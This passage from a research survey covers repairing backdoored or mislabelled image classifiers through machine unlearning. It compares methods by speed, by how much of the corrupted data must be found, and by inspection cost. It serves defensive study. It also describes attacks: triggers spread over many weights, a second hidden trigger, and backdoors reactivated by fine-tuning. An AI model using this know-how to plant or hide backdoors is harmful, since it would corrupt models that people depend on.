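An attacker who knows the repair method could also choose a corruption that defeats it, and Goel and colleagues call for tests against such attackers. Existing results suggest two possible attacks. Against SSD, the attacker could use a trigger whose effect spreads over many weights, as the effect of interclass confusion seems to. Adding a second trigger that inspectors are less likely to recognise could defeat any method that learns from a forget set, as it could defeat retraining.

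None of these methods comes with a guarantee. Retraining at least fails in a known way, because the new model can learn only from the data that remains. A repaired model might keep traces of the backdoor that ordinary tests don't reveal. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) took models that three other defences had apparently repaired and fine-tuned them for a few epochs on data containing a small number of poisoned samples. The attack's success rate rose above 80% in most cases, while models that had never had a backdoor resisted the same fine-tuning.

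Zhu and colleagues describe this fine-tuning as an attack, but a developer could do it by accident. The retain set still contains the 400 missed images, so a routine update that reuses it could reactivate the backdoor months after a successful repair. The developer can check for this before releasing the model by fine-tuning a copy on the retain set for a few epochs and testing it on new pictures with the patch.

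## What this means for judging methods by efficiency

A company that has to delete someone's photographs from a trained model can always do so by retraining without them. Other methods can at best match that result, so the main reason to use one is to save time or money. This is why speed matters so much in privacy research. Researchers who work on corrupted data have mostly judged methods by efficiency too, even though retraining may not fix the model when the developer has missed some of the corrupted samples.

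### How researchers measure speed

Santana and Cordeiro use *run-time efficiency*, a measure from the paper that introduced SalUn. It is the number of minutes a method takes, so a lower figure is better. The table shows their results for Food-101N, the food photographs with real labelling errors. The last column compares each method's improvement in accuracy with retraining's.

| Method | Minutes | Speed-up over retraining | Share of retraining's improvement |
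|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 422.3 | 1 | 100% |
| MUNBa | 90.6 | 4.7 | 50% |
| SalUn | 45.3 | 9.3 | 54% |
| Random labelling | 41.3 | 10.2 | 62% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 11.7 | 53% |
| Gradient ascent | 9.1 | 46.6 | None |

Gradient ascent was by far the fastest method, but it left the model slightly less accurate than before. MUNBa took two and a half times as long as fine-tuning and did no better.

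These speed-ups are rough estimates, because each comes from a single run. Training the original model took 703 minutes, so retraining took 40% less time. If training time is proportional to the number of images, the forget set contained about 40% of the dataset, which is twice the error rate that Santana and Cordeiro give. Either the forget set included many correctly labelled images, or something else slowed the original run.

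On CIFAR-100, with half the labels wrong in ways that depend on the image, random labelling took 1.15 minutes and retraining took 15.10. Random labelling was therefore about 13 times faster, although the paper says roughly twenty. The higher figure may come from the number of epochs, which was 200 for retraining and 10 for unlearning. But each epoch of random labelling took longer, because it went through all the images, while retraining used only the correctly labelled half. Fine-tuning, which also used only that half, was about 23 times faster than retraining.

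In the 2023 competition, Triantafillou and colleagues set a time limit instead of scoring speed. They rejected any entry that took more than roughly 20% of the time needed for retraining. In practice, an entry had eight hours to unlearn the forget set 512 times, or about 56 seconds each time. Finishing faster earned nothing extra, since the score combined only forgetting and accuracy.

Schoepf and colleagues allowed REM and the other unlearning methods at most 10 epochs, compared with 40 for the original training. Ten epochs of REM probably take more than a quarter of the original training time, because REM trains an enlarged network on all the data and also passes the forget set through the original neurons separately.

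### Speed-ups over a repair that fails

Goel and colleagues also timed the methods in their benchmark. The table shows each method's average run time alongside its results for the trigger patch on CIFAR when the developer has found half of the poisoned images.

| Method | Minutes | Speed-up over retraining | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 49.9 | 1 | Remains |
| Bad Teacher | 33.2 | 1.5 | Remains |
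| SCRUB | 16.9 | 3.0 | Remains |
| Fine-tuning | 10.5 | 4.7 | Remains |
| SSD | 1.8 | 28 | Removed, but the model gets worse at ordinary pictures |

By the standards of privacy research, fine-tuning does well here because it gives much the same result as retraining in about a fifth of the time. But the resulting model still has a backdoor.

Goel and colleagues conclude that researchers need to look beyond faster approximations of retraining when some corrupted samples have not been identified. Speed still matters to them and to Schoepf and colleagues, since both papers describe the task as removing the corruption efficiently.

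Their results have two further implications that they don't state. First, a speed-up over retraining is no longer informative on its own, because it compares a method with a procedure the developer has no reason to use. Second, a method can become a worse repair by imitating retraining more closely. For example, a method that imitated retraining perfectly and instantly would have the best possible speed-up but would reproduce the backdoor every time.

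A method slower than retraining could therefore also be worth using. Suppose a method took 100 minutes, removed the backdoor after the developer had found only 50 poisoned images, and left ordinary accuracy unchanged. Its speed-up would be 0.5, so a limit like the competition's would exclude it, but for a developer with 50 known images it would still be better than anything in the table.

The limit of 10 epochs may therefore be stricter than the problem requires. REM repaired far more of the corrupted images than retraining did at half capacity, so a developer might reasonably let it run for 40 epochs or more if that improved the result. But the extra training could also do harm, because the original neurons would have more time to relearn the corruption from the missed samples. Only an experiment without the limit would show which effect is larger.

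### The discovery rate that a method needs

Goel and colleagues suggest a score that doesn't depend on speed. They ask how much of the corrupted data the developer has to find before a method comes close to the clean-data model. For a method *U*,

needed discovery rate = smallest *d* at which corrected accuracy (*U*, *d*) ≥ 0.9 · corrected accuracy of the clean-data model

If the clean-data model correctly classifies 90% of patched pictures, a method has to reach 0.9 times that, or 81%. The factor of 0.9 is only an example, and a developer could set a higher target.

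For the trigger patch on CIFAR, retraining needs a discovery rate above 80%. Goel and colleagues report that SSD restored corrected accuracy at 10%, the lowest rate they tested. For interclass confusion, SSD never improved on the original model, so no discovery rate would be enough.

SSD's score on CIFAR-10 is sensitive to the target. After SSD, the model classified about 82% of ordinary pictures correctly on average, and it probably does no better on patched ones. The clean-data model should classify about 91% of ordinary pictures correctly, and nine tenths of that is also about 82%. So SSD might pass at 10% discovery with a target of 0.85 and fail at every discovery rate with a target of 0.95. The problem is smaller on CIFAR-100, where SSD did less damage.

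A method can also have a low needed discovery rate and still damage performance on inputs that the corruption doesn't affect. For example, it might restore accuracy on cats and dogs but ruin it on lorries. The score therefore needs a second condition, such as keeping utility within one percentage point of the clean-data model's. SSD would fail that condition on both CIFAR datasets.

Researchers can calculate the score only in experiments, where they know all the corrupted samples and can train the clean-data model. A developer would have to assume that the published figure applies to a new model and a new kind of corruption. That assumption is especially risky for retraining, because its success seems to depend on how many poisoned samples remain. If at most 20 images could be missed without harm, a developer would need to find 96% of 500 poisoned images but 99.6% of 5,000.

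### The cost of inspection

The discovery rate a method needs matters because finding corrupted samples takes work. If people check images at random from a set of 50,000, they have to check about 5,000 to find 10% of the corrupted ones and about 40,000 to find 80%.

Suppose one person needs five seconds to check an image and recognises every poisoned one. With the run times of Goel and colleagues, the totals are:

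| Repair | Images to check | Inspection | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD at 10% discovery | 5,000 | 6.9 hours | 2 minutes |
| Retraining at 80% discovery | 40,000 | 55.6 hours | 50 minutes |

Even the second row is optimistic, because 80% was not enough for retraining to remove the backdoor. A speed-up measures only the 48 minutes of computing that SSD saves. SSD also saves almost 49 hours of inspection, about 60 times as much.

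More generally, if *N* is the number of images, *t* the time to check one, *d* the needed discovery rate and *c* the computing time,

total time = *t* · *N* · *d* + *c*

A method that needs less discovery but more computing is faster overall if it saves more inspection time than it adds in computing time. In this example, a method that worked at 10% discovery could run for two days and still finish before retraining at 80%. If the developer compared money instead of time, and an hour of inspection cost more than an hour of computing, the method could run even longer and still cost less than retraining.

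A bigger dataset doesn't change this comparison much, because the time for both inspection and retraining grows with the number of images. Retraining took about 0.06 seconds of computing per image, while raising the discovery rate from 10% to 80% takes 3.5 seconds of a person's time per image. A bigger model matters more because it needs more computing per image. If it needed 60 times as much, retraining would take about as long as the extra inspection.

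However, the example assumes that the developer searches only by random inspection. SCR, the detector that Yang and colleagues tested on the same kind of patch, needed only 300 verified clean images on CIFAR-10. Checking those would take about 25 minutes, and retraining another 50. Even with the detector's run time added, this could easily be faster than inspecting 5,000 images for SSD. It should also give a better model, since retraining after SCR removed the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. So retraining can still be part of the faster repair even though it needs more of the corrupted data to be found, provided that a good detector exists for that kind of corruption.

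The amount of data inspectors have to check also depends on whether a method needs a fixed share of the corrupted samples or a fixed number of them. With 10% of the poisoned images identified, SSD had 50 to work with. If it always needs about 50, and 1% of the data is poisoned, inspectors have to check about 5,000 images, whatever the size of the dataset. If it instead needs 10% of the poisoned images, they would have to check 100 million images in a dataset of a billion, which would take one person about 139,000 hours.

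Goel and colleagues varied the number of poisoned CIFAR images from 100 to 1,000 and describe the results as consistent. If that holds for SSD at the lowest discovery rate, knowing ten of the 100 poisoned images was enough. A fixed requirement of 50 known images would then be unlikely, but a smaller one would still be possible. A better test would keep the number of known images fixed while increasing both the size of the dataset and the number of poisoned images.

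### When computing time still matters

Computing time is still a good way to compare methods when retraining works. It usually does when all the corrupted data has been found, and probably also for many scattered label errors when some are missed. One exception, if the result holds up, is Santana and Cordeiro's experiment with foreign images, in which the retrained model was less accurate than the untreated one even though the forget set was complete. Their other timed comparisons also used the whole supplied or planted set of errors as the forget set. On Food-101N, losing about one point of accuracy to save more than six hours is a reasonable trade-off to consider. The trade-off is less attractive on CIFAR-100, where random labelling saved 14 minutes and was about three points less accurate than retraining.

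Santana and Cordeiro tested only one fairly small network, a ResNet-18, and acknowledge that they extrapolated the argument about compute to larger models. The extrapolation is reasonable, since a training run that uses more compute leaves more to save. But it assumes that ten epochs, or a similarly small share of the original training, would also be enough to repair a large model.

Developers may also have to repair a model more than once. If inspectors report after every 5,000 images, ten reports would mean ten repairs. Retraining each time would take more than eight hours in total at the speed Goel and colleagues measured, compared with 18 minutes for SSD. Goel and colleagues point out that a company may want to keep its service running while it fixes the model. A quick repair that removes most of the harm could be useful in the meantime, even if the developer plans to retrain once the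 search is over.

The run time of a single repair excludes the search for good settings, which can take most of the computing. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for SSD at each discovery rate and reported the best. Fifty separate runs of 1.8 minutes would take 90 minutes, nearly twice as long as retraining, though the true figure may be lower because SSD can measure the importance of each weight once and reuse the result. For SCRUB, eight runs of 16.9 minutes would take about 135 minutes. Retraining needs no such search because it reuses the original settings.

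The search is hard to skip for SSD. Goel and colleagues found that its results were very sensitive to the settings, and that only a few of the settings that best preserved ordinary accuracy also removed the backdoor. Potion avoids much of this work by choosing its threshold automatically, but it ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte graphics card when Schoepf and colleagues tried it on a vision transformer. A developer with that card couldn't use Potion on that model, however good its needed discovery rate.

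Checking the result also takes computing. The most thorough privacy test that Triantafillou and colleagues describe repeats the evaluation 20 times, each with 1,024 newly retrained models, for a total of 20,480. The version used in the competition needed 512. They warn that an evaluation requiring more computing than retraining defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning, unless the results carry over to new forget sets.

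Repairs can avoid much of this computation because they don't have to be indistinguishable from retraining. A developer who knows the trigger can test a repair without retraining any models, by adding the trigger to ordinary test pictures and counting the correct answers. Testing is much harder if nobody knows what the trigger looks like.

### Theory on the cost of unlearning

In *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) study how accurate an unlearned model can be, leaving aside computing time. They consider models whose error surface is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, which is true of some simple models but not of deep networks.

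In their setting, someone deletes up to *m* of *n* training samples and may choose the most damaging ones to delete. If the model has *k* weights and the unlearning method must satisfy the (ε, δ) definition, the smallest achievable excess error is roughly proportional to

1/*n* + (*m*/*n*)² · e^(−2ε/(*k* + 2))

Excess error is the model's expected error on new data minus the lowest possible expected error. The first term comes from the limited number of samples, and the second comes from deletion. For retraining, the second term is (*m*/*n*)². With *n* = 50,000 samples and *m* = 500 deletions, the terms for retraining are 0.00002 and 0.0001, so deletion accounts for most of the total.

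A method can do much better than retraining only if ε is large compared with the number of weights. In a model with ten weights, ε = 12 would reduce the second term by 86%. But the guarantee would then be too weak to be useful, because it would allow a property to be about 160,000 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. At any useful level of privacy, retraining is therefore close to the best possible in this setting. This supports comparing privacy methods by speed, since there is little accuracy to gain.

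Unlearning may not save much time either. An earlier paper by Allouah and colleagues analysed a method that starts from the trained model and continues optimising on the retain set. Regehr and colleagues found an error in the paper's accuracy analysis, and list the method as only logarithmically faster than retraining. As a rough example, suppose each pass through the data halves the distance to the lowest point of the bowl. Starting 100 times closer would then save only about seven passes.

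This saving could be smaller for corrupted data. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that removing poison takes a larger change in the weights than removing clean samples does. If the trained model were ten times further from the target, the method in this example would need three or four more passes.

The most accurate method that Regehr and colleagues found is no faster than retraining, because retraining is one of its steps. When ε is large, it usually returns a model close to the one trained on all the data, including the samples it was supposed to forget. Their theory assumes that all the samples come from the same distribution as the data on which the model will be used, so the deleted samples are sound and retaining their influence improves accuracy. If the deleted samples were poisoned, the same method would usually return a model very close to the faulty one.
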